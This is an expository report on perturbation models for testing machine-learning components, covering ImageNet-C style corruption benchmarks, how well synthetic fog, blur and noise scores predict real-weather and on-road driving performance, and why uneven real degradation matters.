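# Realistic perturbation models for assessing machine-learning components

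## What is a perturbation model, and how is it used to assess a component?

A perturbation model is a set of deliberate changes to data, such as added noise, fog or blur, together with the probability of each kind, strength and combination. Engineers use perturbation models to estimate how a machine-learning component (ML component), which is trained on data and forms part of a larger system, will perform when the quality of its data falls. Software can make these changes easily and in any quantity. The component's score on the changed data is a good guide to its performance in the field only if the changes, and the mixture of them, closely resemble what happens there.

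A pedestrian detector in a car, for example, receives an image from a camera and returns a box around each person it finds, with a confidence score. The car acts on boxes whose score exceeds a fixed threshold. The detector's makers train it on images in which people have drawn the correct boxes, then test it on other images labeled the same way. If nearly all of those images show clear days, the makers know the detector's error rate on clear days but very little about how it performs in fog.

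Collecting foggy images is the obvious but slow remedy. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) report that the 4,006 driving images in *ACDC*, which show fog, rain, snow and darkness, took an average of 3.3 hours each to label, or about 13,000 hours in total. Their annotators assigned a class to every pixel, which takes far longer than drawing the boxes a pedestrian detector needs. Some conditions are also scarcer than others. In BDD100K, a large public driving dataset, night scenes make up 40% of the images with boxes, but only 23 of the 10,000 pixel-labelled images show fog. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) combined 51 phone pictures from around Zurich with 50 from the web to get just 101 real foggy images.

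Perturbing existing images avoids most of this work. Software that adds fog to a clear image leaves the pedestrians where they were, so the existing bounding boxes remain valid, and the clear original gives an exact comparison. To get even an approximate comparison with real weather, Sakaridis and colleagues drove each route a second time in good conditions and matched the frames by GPS.

A clear-day test can miss total failures. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three person detectors for search-and-rescue drones on images from calm, clear daylight and on perturbed copies. Cutting the simulated light by about 4.5 photographic stops, to roughly a twentieth, reduced recall (the share of people found) to zero for all three. On 300 real drone images taken at night, only 2 of 759 people were detected. This is a preprint by two high-school authors, who did not fit their perturbation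 severities to real incidents, so the figures need independent confirmation. The danger they describe is still clear, because an operator who sees an empty result can't tell whether the ground is empty or the detector has missed everyone on it.

### Notation

Write a perturbation as

x' = T(x; s)

where x is the clean data item, x' the perturbed one, and T the procedure that turns the first into the second. The condition s gives the kind of perturbation and its severity, which may be a step on a benchmark's own scale or a physical quantity such as visibility in metres. It can also name a combination, such as rain with motion blur. T usually contains some chance, so that two images with "fog, severity 3" receive different fog.

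A perturbation model consists of T and a probability distribution q(s) over conditions. Let e(s) be the detector's average error on test images perturbed under condition s, for instance the share of pedestrians it misses. The expected error under the perturbation model is then

R(q) = Σ q(s) · e(s)

with the sum running over all conditions. In use, the conditions follow some other distribution, p(s), and the degradation comes from the world, the sensor or the data collection instead of from T. Let r(s) be the detector's error under the real degradation. The quantity that the engineer wants is

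R(p) = Σ p(s) · r(s)

and the gap between the two splits exactly into two parts:

R(q) − R(p) = Σ [q(s) − p(s)] · e(s) + Σ p(s) · [e(s) − r(s)]

The first sum comes from using the wrong mixture of conditions (the wrong q), and the second comes from using perturbations that affect the component differently from real ones (the wrong T).

As an invented example, suppose the detector misses 5% of pedestrians in clear air, 20% in synthetic light fog and 60% in synthetic dense fog. Weighting the three conditions equally gives an average error of 28.3%. If the car meets clear air 95% of the time, light fog 4% and dense fog 1%, the average is about 6.2%. If the detector misses 80% of pedestrians in real dense fog, this second average rises by only 0.2 percentage points, but the car is much more dangerous in dense fog than the test implied. An engineer therefore needs the separate values of e(s) as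 well as their average.

Using a single q(s) for all data is a simplification. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) gives each data item its own distribution of perturbations, since a temperature sensor, for example, may be noisier at high readings than at low ones. The method draws many perturbed copies of an item from that distribution and counts how often the component's answer changes. It needs no correct label because it compares each answer with the component's own answer to the original item. However, it requires expert knowledge of the application, and the sampling becomes impractical when the input has many dimensions, as images do.

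### Conditions of use

Three terms from engineering and statistics describe p(s) and related concepts. The first, the operational design domain, is the stated set of conditions under which a system's makers intend it to work, such as urban roads in daylight with visibility above a given distance. It doesn't specify how common each condition is.

The operational profile supplies the frequencies. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) takes the idea from software engineering, where J. D. Musa's 1993 work is the usual reference, and defines the profile as a probability density Op(x) over all possible inputs, which gives the probability that x is the next input. A classifier's unreliability is then the probability that it misclassifies an input drawn from that density. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components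 in System Assurance* (2021) uses the same definition in safety arguments. The distribution p(s) is a coarser version of this profile, defined over conditions instead of individual images. Estimating it from weather records or fleet logs is a separate task.

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a component trained on and the data it receives in use. Fog can cause it, as can a new city, a different camera or a change in what people wear. Adding noise to old images does not reproduce the last three. Scher and Trügler point out that the perturbations can also change after deployment and differ from those the engineer modelled, in which case a q that once matched p no longer does.

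### The wrong T and the wrong q

Blur illustrates the problem of choosing the wrong T. Defocus depends on the lens and each object's distance, and motion blur depends on how things move while the shutter is open, whereas smoothing by the camera's processing is often uniform across the picture. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, warn that a detector that copes with a benchmark's "Gaussian Blur" may still fail under motion blur or defocus that looks much the same. They also show that two software packages use different severity schedules for "Gaussian Blur", so level 3 in one does not correspond to level 3 in the other.

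Matching the overall strength of an effect is not enough either. The simulated smoke and simulated dust in Vinaykumar and Kamasani's work reduce image contrast almost equally at the highest severity (to 0.0475 and 0.0489 on the same measure), but one of their detectors found 39% of people under one and 6% under the other. The two perturbations differ in colour, graininess and how the haze varies across the frame, and these differences evidently affect detection.

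q can be wrong even when the images are perfect. Real test sets also have a mixture of conditions, and Sakaridis and colleagues chose ACDC's deliberately. It has about a thousand images for each of four conditions (fog, night, rain and snow), and they kept only the stretches where the condition was intense. This makes the test demanding, but drivers don't meet the four conditions in equal proportions, so the average score over the set doesn't estimate error on the road.

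### The ImageNet-C recipe

Most later benchmarks of this kind descend from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection for object recognition. They call their perturbations "corruptions". There are 15 in the main set:

| Group | Perturbations |
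|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each comes at five severities, which makes 75 perturbed versions of the validation set. The procedure starts with a classifier that has never trained on these perturbations. The tester measures its error E(s, c) for every perturbation c and severity s (here s stands for severity alone), adds up the five errors for each perturbation, and divides by the corresponding sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

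CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

where A is AlexNet's error. The division is there because some perturbations are harder than others. AlexNet's average error was 92.3% under impulse noise and 56.5% under brightness changes. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the plain average of the 15 values of CE, expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 by construction. ResNet-50, a stronger classifier from 2015, scored 76.7.

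Hendrycks and Dietterich also proposed a relative version, which first subtracts each classifier's error on clean images and so measures only the increase in error under perturbation. ResNet-50 scored 105 on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet. The newer network made fewer mistakes on perturbed images mainly because it made fewer mistakes on all images. These results are historical, but researchers have continued to use the method. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the same 15 perturbations to object detectors. Becker and colleagues still used the five-level format in 2026, with 59 perturbation operators from three software sources.

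### Equal averaging as a choice of q

Hendrycks and Dietterich's formal definition of robustness weights each perturbation by a probability meant to approximate its real-world frequency. Their metric instead gives equal weight to all fifteen perturbations and to the five severities of each.

In the detector benchmark, Michaelis and colleagues define mean performance under corruption as the unweighted average over 15 perturbations and five severities. The implied q(s) is 1/75 for each combination and zero for clean images. For a car, this would mean that the densest synthetic fog is exactly as common as the mildest change in brightness, that views through frosted glass are as common as snow, and that clear weather never occurs. One standard detector kept 33% of its clean performance on street scenes under this weighting. The figure is useful for comparing detectors, but it does not predict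 how well one would perform on the road.

The mCE also weights perturbations unequally because its formula divides by AlexNet's error, so a percentage point of error counts for more where AlexNet did well. Calculated from AlexNet's published errors, the weights are about 9.1% for brightness and 5.6% for impulse noise, compared with 6.7% each in a flat average. A different baseline would produce a different q, so Hendrycks and Dietterich's remark that any baseline would do is true only for putting the perturbations on a common scale.

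Choosing which perturbations to list is also part of choosing q, since any perturbation left off the list has probability zero. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, objected that ImageNet-C has three noises and four blurs, nearly half the total, but no occlusion, translation or rotation. They found that networks trained on one noise also became robust to the other noises, and likewise for blurs, so the benchmark measures much the same ability several times. Their own list of ten is biased in a different way, because they dropped JPEG compression on the grounds that it barely hurt their network. That is a poor reason to leave out something a camera may do to every frame.

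Equal weights are reasonable for ranking general-purpose models. A fixed list with fixed weights stops researchers from picking the conditions that favor their own method. Michaelis and colleagues add that nobody can foresee every condition a car will meet, and that a wide range of unfamiliar perturbations is the best available proxy for the unforeseen. The makers of one detector for one car have a narrower question, and the choice of weights matters to the answer. ResNet-50's average error, for example, is about 32% under brightness changes and 71% under Gaussian noise, and changing q can produce almost any figure in between.

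### Testing, augmenting and damaging

Engineers put perturbations to three uses, and the same software often serves all of them.

In testing, the component is already finished, and the engineer perturbs only the test data. Everything else stays fixed, including the confidence threshold. Vinaykumar and Kamasani set each detector's threshold once, on clean images, and kept it for every condition, because a deployed detector cannot adjust its threshold when smoke appears.

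Augmentation means adding perturbed copies to the training set to try to make the component more robust. Laugros and colleagues measured the benefit with a score, accuracy on perturbed images divided by accuracy on clean ones. Training on all ten of their perturbations raised the average score from 0.85 to 0.97. When they left Gaussian noise out of the training and tested on it, the score rose only from 0.81 to 0.83. A component that has trained on the test perturbations will therefore look more robust than it is. For this reason, users of ImageNet-C and its detector counterpart are asked to keep the 15 test perturbations out of training and are given four others for tuning.

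The third use is to damage the training data deliberately. An engineer might delete a tenth of the pedestrian boxes, or shift them sideways, then train a new detector on the result and compare it with one trained on the intact data. Here T acts on labels as well as images, and the test data are usually clean. The experiment simulates careless or faulty data collection and measures how well the training process tolerates it. Scher and Trügler call this tolerance fundamentally different from the robustness of a trained classifier, and a good result on one is no evidence about the other.

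### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change chosen because it makes a particular component fail. The standard formulation is to find, among all changes δ to the image no larger than a small budget b, the one that does the most damage. A common method computes, for each pixel, the direction of change that most increases the component's error, and moves every pixel a tiny step that way. The perturbation therefore depends on the component, unlike fog. A perturbation model, in the notation above, draws s from q without using the detector.

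The distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example is a poor general measure of safety, because it describes the worst case rather than the average. Scher and Trügler show that one input may be close to a failure that lies in a single narrow direction, while another is further from failures that surround it on many sides, and random disturbance can be equally likely to make either one fail. On two small datasets, ranking individual predictions by this distance and by their chance of failing under random disturbance gave partly different orders.

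Training experiments point the same way, though less clearly. Laugros and colleagues found that augmentation with ordinary perturbations did not protect networks against attacks, and that networks trained against attacks had the same average robustness to ordinary perturbations as an untreated network, about 0.85. They concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. But the averages matched because gains and losses cancelled in an equally weighted mean. The attack-trained networks did much better on Gaussian noise (0.91 to 0.96, against 0.81) and on blur, and worse on contrast loss and translation. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that one defence against attacks made a network's answers considerably steadier under mild everyday perturbations. Training against attacks might well help when a camera's main problem is sensor noise, but Laugros and colleagues' results suggest it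 would do harm when the main problem is low contrast.

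## Do scores under synthetic perturbations predict performance in operation?

An engineer might use a score under synthetic fog to predict three things about real fog: which of two pedestrian detectors will miss fewer people, what share of people a given detector will miss, and whether the car that relies on it will hit anyone. A score can predict one of these well without predicting the others. Choosing the better detector only requires that e(s), the error under synthetic fog, and r(s), the error under real fog, rank the detectors in the same order. Predicting the share of misses requires e(s) to be close to r(s). Collisions depend on more than either error, because missing a pedestrian in one frame may do no harm but missing the same pedestrian for two seconds can be fatal.

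Nearly all the evidence concerns the choice between models. Researchers score many models on both synthetic and real data and calculate how closely the two sets of scores move together. For n models with synthetic scores x₁ … xₙ and real scores y₁ … yₙ, Pearson's correlation coefficient (written C here to keep it apart from r(s)) is

C = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. C is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variance in the real scores that a straight line through the synthetic scores accounts for. A correlation of 0.5 therefore accounts for a quarter of the variance, not half.

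### Clean accuracy as a rival explanation

Better networks tend to do better on every test, so synthetic and real scores can correlate even if the synthetic perturbation doesn't resemble anything in the real world. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem by scoring 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. The classifiers included 78 standard networks, 86 with some treatment meant to make them robust, and 30 trained on far more data than usual.

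The synthetic conditions included 38 perturbations such as noise, blur and weather effects, along with adversarial ones. For natural conditions, Taori and colleagues used seven datasets of unmodified images, including ImageNetV2, a second test set collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. ObjectNet shows familiar objects in varied scenes, and two other datasets consist of neighbouring video frames that look alike to people but that classifiers often label differently.

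Among standard networks, clean accuracy (accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images) predicted accuracy on new photographs very well. A linear fit explained essentially all the variance in ImageNetV2 accuracy (1.00 to two decimals) and 0.95 of the variance in ObjectNet accuracy. An engineer choosing between two standard networks for similar photographs could pick the one with the higher clean accuracy.

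To see what robustness adds, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is classifier f's accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the accuracy a standard network with the same acc₁ would reach on the shifted set. They estimated β by fitting a straight line to the standard networks' accuracies on the two sets, after rescaling both with the logit function, ln(x / (1 − x)).

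They use two imaginary classifiers to show why a measure of effective robustness is needed. Under the shift, one falls from 80% to 75% accuracy and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate, but it has lost 14 points while the first has lost 5. If the trend line predicted 70% for the first and 82% for the second (figures invented for this report), their effective robustness would be +5 and −6 points.

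Most of the apparent transfer disappeared when Taori and colleagues accounted for clean accuracy. For networks outside the standard group, effective robustness under synthetic perturbations had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which accounts for about 6% of the variance. For adversarial perturbations, the correlation was −0.05. Several networks were far above the trend under synthetic perturbations but on or near it for ImageNetV2. No single perturbation consistently predicted performance on all the natural datasets. Performance under brightness changes and Gaussian blur correlated better than most with performance on newly collected photographs, but networks trained on these perturbations showed no substantial effective robustness on those photographs.

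Networks trained against adversarial attacks were an exception, scoring on average 6.7 and 4.9 points above the trend on the two video datasets. But this training also lowered their accuracy in general, and on one of the datasets the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the same network without it. A combination of two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, did better, putting a network 11.2 points above the trend on a dataset of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

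These results are from 2020, and the networks are now old. The results also have limited bearing on a car in fog. ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet in how people selected the pictures, and adding blur doesn't imitate that difference. ImageNet-ES, a dataset shot with a physical camera under controlled light and camera settings, comes closer to sensor degradation. Taori and colleagues leave open whether a particular perturbation predicts a particular natural shift. Synthetic fog could predict real fog well even though an average over 38 perturbations predicts ImageNetV2 badly. Their control for clean accuracy still matters in any such comparison, but later studies have often left it out.

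### Choosing perturbations that correlate better

If an average over many perturbations predicts poorly, the cause may be duplicates in the list. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) introduces a way to find them. To compare blur and noise, for example, the method trains three identical networks: one with blurred images added, one with noisy images added and one on clean images alone. It divides the blur-trained network's gain over the clean one on noisy images by the noise-trained network's gain on the same images. It then does the same with the roles exchanged and averages the two fractions, counting a negative result as zero. The overlap is 1 for identical perturbations and 0 if training on either gives no protection against the other.

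The scores extend the same team's 2019 finding about noises and blurs. In ImageNet-C, these two groups also overlap with each other and with pixelation and JPEG compression, and all of these perturbations damage fine detail. Four networks known for their robustness had corruption errors 10 to 22 points lower than a standard ResNet-50 on the eight perturbations that overlap most, but only 5 to 10 points lower on the other seven.

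Laugros and colleagues also tested the same four networks on two perturbations that overlapped with nothing in ImageNet-C. One masks the edges of the picture and the other covers a random square. The network trained with DeepAugment had the lowest error on both parts of ImageNet-C but the highest under both masks, higher even than the standard ResNet-50. An engineer whose cameras often have mud on the lens could easily pick the worst network by trusting the benchmark.

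In a second paper, *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) used the overlap score to sort 40 candidate perturbations into six groups. Five have an obvious visual meaning (spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions), and the sixth is a mixture. They then randomly generated a thousand benchmarks for each design. For each benchmark, they calculated how closely the accuracy losses of 21 networks followed the same networks' losses on each of five natural datasets, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a set of hand-drawn sketches.

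Benchmarks correlated better with the natural datasets when their perturbations came from more groups. The average correlation was 0.668 for benchmarks of six perturbations from only two groups, and 0.716 when all six groups contributed one each. With three perturbations from every group, 18 in all, it reached 0.748. An even split between groups also helped. Among benchmarks of twelve perturbations covering all six groups, the average fell from 0.740 for an even split to 0.680 for the most uneven. The correlation was 0.702 for ImageNet-C and 0.650 for ImageNet-P, a related benchmark made of sequences of slightly perturbed images.

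The balanced lists improve modestly on ImageNet-C, explaining about 56% of the variance compared with about 49%. On ImageNetV2, however, their correlation was 0.785, lower than the 0.857 and 0.920 of the two existing benchmarks.

Those figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found on the same dataset, because the two teams measured different things. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, because industrial users look at that number, and didn't subtract what clean accuracy would predict. They say that comparing drops is only fair between networks of similar clean accuracy, and that theirs meet this condition. But their 21 networks range from a small ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt-101 with extra pretraining, and networks that different in size and training usually differ considerably on clean images too. Some of the correlation therefore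 probably reflects general quality. This objection applies less to the finding about balance, since every comparison used the same networks. That finding supports spreading q(s) across perturbations that affect networks differently, at least for an engineer who doesn't yet know p(s).

### Synthetic weather against real weather

Photographs of household objects poorly represent driving conditions such as a wet road at night. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of synthetic and real corruptions for driving. It studies semantic segmentation models, which assign a class such as road, car or person to every pixel. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries, taken in ordinary weather. The paper lists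 26 combinations of architecture and feature extractor for Cityscapes, from the 2015 network UNet to much newer ones such as Mask2Former and InternImage.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested each model on synthetic and real perturbations. The synthetic test applied the 15 ImageNet-C perturbations to the Cityscapes validation images at severity 3, because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong for the task. The real test used ACDC's photographs of fog, rain, snow and night. The main score was mean intersection over union. For each class, this divides the number of pixels that both the model and the human annotators assign to the class by the number that either assigns to it. The results are then averaged over the classes, and a higher score is better.

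The table gives their correlations and adds two conversions. The last column estimates how often, of two models drawn at random, the one with the better synthetic score would also have the better real score. Guessing would give 50%. The estimate is ½ + arcsin(C)/π, which assumes that the scores follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, so the percentages are rough.

| Synthetic condition | Real condition | Correlation C | C² | Pairs in the right order |
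|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | ACDC overall | 0.759 | 58% | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% | 59% |

Models' worst scores across the 15 perturbations correlated slightly more strongly with their ACDC scores than their mean scores did. When segmentation accuracy was measured by metrics other than intersection over union, the overall correlations ranged from 0.688 to 0.858.

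Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the strong overall figure that synthetic perturbations are a reliable proxy, so "we do not need to go into the wild" to capture such images. Their fog and night results contradict this. On these estimates, a team that tested two models on synthetic fog would pick the better one for foggy roads about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Synthetic tests are even less reliable for night. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that synthetic perturbations aren't reliable for every condition, which is what their data support. Identifying the conditions where synthetic tests fail required the real photographs in ACDC.

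*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group at Mannheim, repeats the claim and treats the weak positive correlations for fog and brightness as further support. They are weak support at best. If each figure is based on 26 independent models, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.65 for fog and from −0.13 to 0.60 for night, so both include zero. The interval for snow, from 0.72 to 0.94, doesn't overlap with either. Many of the models share components, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

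The result for night is poor because the brightness perturbation in the released ImageNet-C code only adds light to a picture, so it tests a model only on overexposure. Agnihotri and colleagues attribute the fog result to synthetic fog misrepresenting how real fog distorts a scene.

Scores under synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog much better than scores under synthetic fog did, even though synthetic frost lays a semi-transparent picture of ice crystals over the image. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that the models may process frost and real fog somewhat similarly. Frost may also be a demanding test that separates strong models from weak ones, and the strong ones may do well in fog too. If so, a high correlation does not prove that a perturbation looks like its real counterpart or harms a model in the same way.

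Clean accuracy is the obvious candidate for that shared strength, and Agnihotri and colleagues didn't control for it. A partial correlation would do so. If C(e,r) is the correlation between synthetic and real scores, and C(e,c) and C(r,c) are their correlations with the clean score, then the correlation that remains after removing the clean score is

[C(e,r) − C(e,c) · C(r,c)] / √[(1 − C(e,c)²) · (1 − C(r,c)²)]

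Suppose synthetic and real scores each correlate at 0.85 with the clean score. Controlling for the clean score would then reduce the overall correlation from 0.759 to 0.13, and an engineer who already knew the clean scores would learn almost nothing from the synthetic test. If both correlations with the clean score were 0.5, the overall correlation would fall only to 0.68, and the test would be well worth running. Until someone does this calculation with the actual scores, we can't tell from the 0.759 how much the perturbations themselves contribute.

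ACDC comes from a different camera and different roads than Cityscapes, so a model's score on ACDC fog reflects those changes as well as the fog. Synthetic fog on Cityscapes images can't reproduce those changes, and the correlation between synthetic and real scores may be low partly for that reason. Comparing each model's scores on ACDC's bad-weather frames and the accompanying good-weather ones could help separate the effect of weather from that of camera and roads, because only the weather changes between them.

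### The size of the error

Even a perfect correlation leaves the size of the real error unknown. For example, five detectors might miss 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30% of pedestrians in synthetic fog, and 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80% in real fog. The correlation is 1 and the ranking is the same, but the synthetic test understates every detector's miss rate. The formula for C subtracts each set's average and divides by its spread, which removes the information about size.

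With real data, accuracy on one test set can also closely predict accuracy on another even though the two differ. Taori and colleagues fitted a straight line between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on ImageNetV2. The fit was almost perfect, yet every standard network was less accurate on ImageNetV2. One very accurate network did unusually well, losing 7.5 points when the line predicted a loss of 8.6.

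*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* provides a more alarming example, although it compares only synthetic perturbations. It scores 61 object detectors under the ordinary flat perturbations and under a newer set that takes scene depth into account. Average scores under the two sets correlated very strongly, and the paper suggests that most future studies could skip the depth-aware set to save computing time. But it also reports that detectors failed almost completely under a few of the depth-aware perturbations, including fog and two kinds of motion blur. A study that skipped the depth-aware set would rank the detectors correctly but miss these failures.

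An engineer can recover the size by calibration. If real error follows synthetic error along a line,

r(s) = a + b · e(s)

then measuring a few models under both conditions gives estimates of a and b, and the line converts further synthetic scores into predictions. In the invented example, a is −10 points and b is 3, so a sixth detector that missed 22% in synthetic fog should miss about 56% in real fog. This takes fewer field images than testing every model on the road, but it does take some. The line also holds only for the fog, camera and family of models that produced it. With a correlation as low as 0.349 it would hardly be worth drawing, since predictions from it would have errors only about 6% smaller than those from assuming that every model performs at the average.

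Without calibration, the error on synthetic images shouldn't be expected to match the error on real ones. Agnihotri and colleagues chose severity 3 as a useful middle setting, and nothing in their procedure ties it to the visibility in ACDC's foggy images. In one passage they rightly limit their conclusion to "relative analysis". Synthetic and real tests can agree on the size of the error when both produce total failure, as they did for Vinaykumar and Kamasani's drone detectors in the dark. This is little evidence that the perturbation is realistic, because many different perturbations could make a detector miss every person.

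### From component error to a failed drive

Even knowing a component's real error isn't enough to predict what a car will do. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) studies 72 camera and lidar perturbations, from recorded data to a moving vehicle. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. The vehicle was a Volkswagen Passat with five cameras, three lidars and computer-controlled steering.

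They tested two driving systems. In the camera system, a single neural network maps the image to a steering command. It was trained on 292,000 images from 150 drives along the street the team later used for testing. The lidar system removes the ground from the point cloud, groups the remaining points into objects and passes boxes around them to a planner, which steers past parked cars. The grouping uses a fixed clustering algorithm with no training, so the lidar results apply to a conventional program, not an ML component.

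The experiment had three stages:

1. Offline, the team perturbed a 128-second recording of 3,840 images and 640 point clouds at every severity. They compared each system's output with its own output on the unperturbed recording. For the camera they used the mean squared difference in steering, and for lidar the share of detections that survived, which they call retention.
2. On the car's own computers, they replayed recorded data and timed each perturbation. Any that took longer than 33 milliseconds per image or 200 per point cloud was too slow for live driving.
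3. On the road, they inserted the remaining perturbations into the live sensor data while the car drove itself at 20 km/h. The street was public and 450 metres long, with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars that partly blocked the lane.

The driving tests started at the highest severity and moved to lower ones only after a failure. A run failed if the car hit something, left the road, steered far too much or too little in a curve, or jerked the wheel too violently for the run to begin.

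Lambertenghi and colleagues then compared the offline measurements with the driving results using Spearman's rank correlation, which is Pearson's formula applied to ranks. They also checked how many of the five combinations of perturbation and severity that scored worst offline were among the five worst on the road.

| Offline measure | Measure on the road | Rank correlation (95% interval) | Shared in the worst five |
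|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: squared steering error | Failure rate | 0.56 (0.46 to 0.64) | 0 of 5 |
| Camera: largest steering deviation | Unsteadiness of steering | 0.48 (0.23 to 0.67) | 1 of 5 |
| Lidar: loss of detections | Failure rate | 0.40 (0.16 to 0.61) | 2 of 5 |
| Lidar: error in object position | Distance from normal path | 0.17 (interval includes zero) | 1 of 5 |

Offline error gives some information about failure, particularly for the camera. But an engineer who can run only a few road tests, and wants to use them on the most dangerous perturbations, would need a much better predictor.

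Some of the mismatches were large. JPEG compression produced an average squared steering error of 0.35 offline, less than half the 0.80 for synthetic raindrops. On the road, the car completed the route under the strongest raindrops but oversteered and failed under JPEG compression at severities 3, 4 and 5.

In offline lidar tests, randomly thinning the point cloud and removing whole laser beams had almost the same effect, leaving an average of 74% and 75% of detections intact. When driving, the car completed the route under the strongest thinning but collided at the two higher severities of beam removal. Impulse noise left more than 96% of detections intact, but the car failed at all three severities.

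Much of the gap between scores on recordings and performance on the road comes from feedback. In a recording, the camera follows the path of the original drive however badly the network steers, whereas on the road each steering error moves the car and changes the next image. Suppose one network steers 0.1 units too far left in every frame, and another errs by 0.3 units, alternately left and right. The second has nine times the squared error (0.09 against 0.01), but its errors largely cancel, while the first network's car drifts steadily towards the kerb. Squared error averaged over frames therefore doesn't show which network's errors are more dangerous.

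Timing mattered for lidar in a similar way. In the lidar runs that succeeded, the system still detected at least 94% of vehicles within five metres. But Lambertenghi and colleagues saw parked cars vanish from the detections and reappear a few frames later, and they think this kept the planner from settling on a path.

Failures also clustered at particular points on the street, such as the start, the curves in the middle and the gaps beside parked cars. The same blur might be harmless on a straight road but cause a crash at a bend, so the worst perturbations could well be different on a street with different curves.

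These numbers call for some caution because the team drove 119 tests, roughly one for each combination of perturbation and severity that it tried in the car. A "failure rate" from one drive can only be 0% or 100%. Many combinations must therefore tie for worst, and the choice of the top five is partly arbitrary, so the rank correlations are more informative than the overlaps. The study also covers only one car, one street and one low speed, and it measures offline error as a change in the system's output, not as a departure from correct driving.

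The study also doesn't test whether the perturbations were realistic. The car, the street and the collisions were real, but the fog and raindrops in these runs came from software that altered the sensor data before it reached the driving system. In the terms used earlier, the study examines the step from e(s) to system failure, but not the difference between e(s) and r(s).

The time limits may have made the perturbations less realistic. The synthetic camera fog took 288 milliseconds per image, which was too slow for the live road tests, and some of the detailed lidar snow models took more than 20 seconds per point cloud. Lambertenghi and colleagues wrote quicker approximations of snow, rain and fog for the live tests, but these don't have the same effect as the detailed models. Average retention was 95% and 88% under the two detailed lidar fogs but 77% under the quick one, which made the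 car fail at every severity. It is unknown whether real fog of any particular density would also make the car fail.

At this level, performance under a synthetic perturbation may be a poor predictor of performance under the real one. The steering network that got through the strongest synthetic raindrops failed all three of its runs in real ones. It was the baseline in a separate experiment on fine-tuning, whose runs covered the full street, including a curve left out of the earlier camera tests, so the longer route may have contributed to the failures.

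## In what ways is real degradation uneven?

Most of the perturbations described so far apply one strength to a whole image, point cloud or recording. Real degradation varies within a single image, from moment to moment and from object to object, and several kinds often occur together. Testing with a perturbation of the right average strength can therefore still give a wrong estimate of the component's error.

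Let u be the severity at one place or moment, and e(u) the component's error there. An even perturbation gives every place the average severity ū, so the test measures e(ū) when it should measure the average of e(u). If the severity varies only a little, the difference is approximately

average of e(u) − e(ū) ≈ ½ · e″(ū) · Var(u)

where e″ is the curvature of the error curve and Var(u) is the variance of the severity. The difference is zero when error rises in a straight line. If a detector copes with light fog but fails quickly as the fog thickens, the curve bends upwards and the even test gives too low an error. If ū is already strong enough to make the detector miss almost everyone, the curve is flattening out and the even test gives too high an error. The formula also assumes that every place is equally difficult and that damage in one place has no effect elsewhere, and neither is generally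 true.

### Within one image

A spot of mud that blocks all the light over 2% of an evenly lit image can hide a pedestrian, while a filter that dims the whole image by 2% removes the same amount of light with no practical effect. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, argues against relying on general measures of image quality because their values may barely change when a local artefact covers a pedestrian or a stop sign.

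Lambertenghi and colleagues drove their test car with real mud on the windshield. The baseline steering network completed all three drives in normal conditions but failed all three with mud, after 43% to 60% of the route. In sun glare it collided on every drive, twice within the first 14% of the route. The team didn't compare the mud with an even dimming of the same average strength, so it's unclear how much of the harm came from the mud's position.

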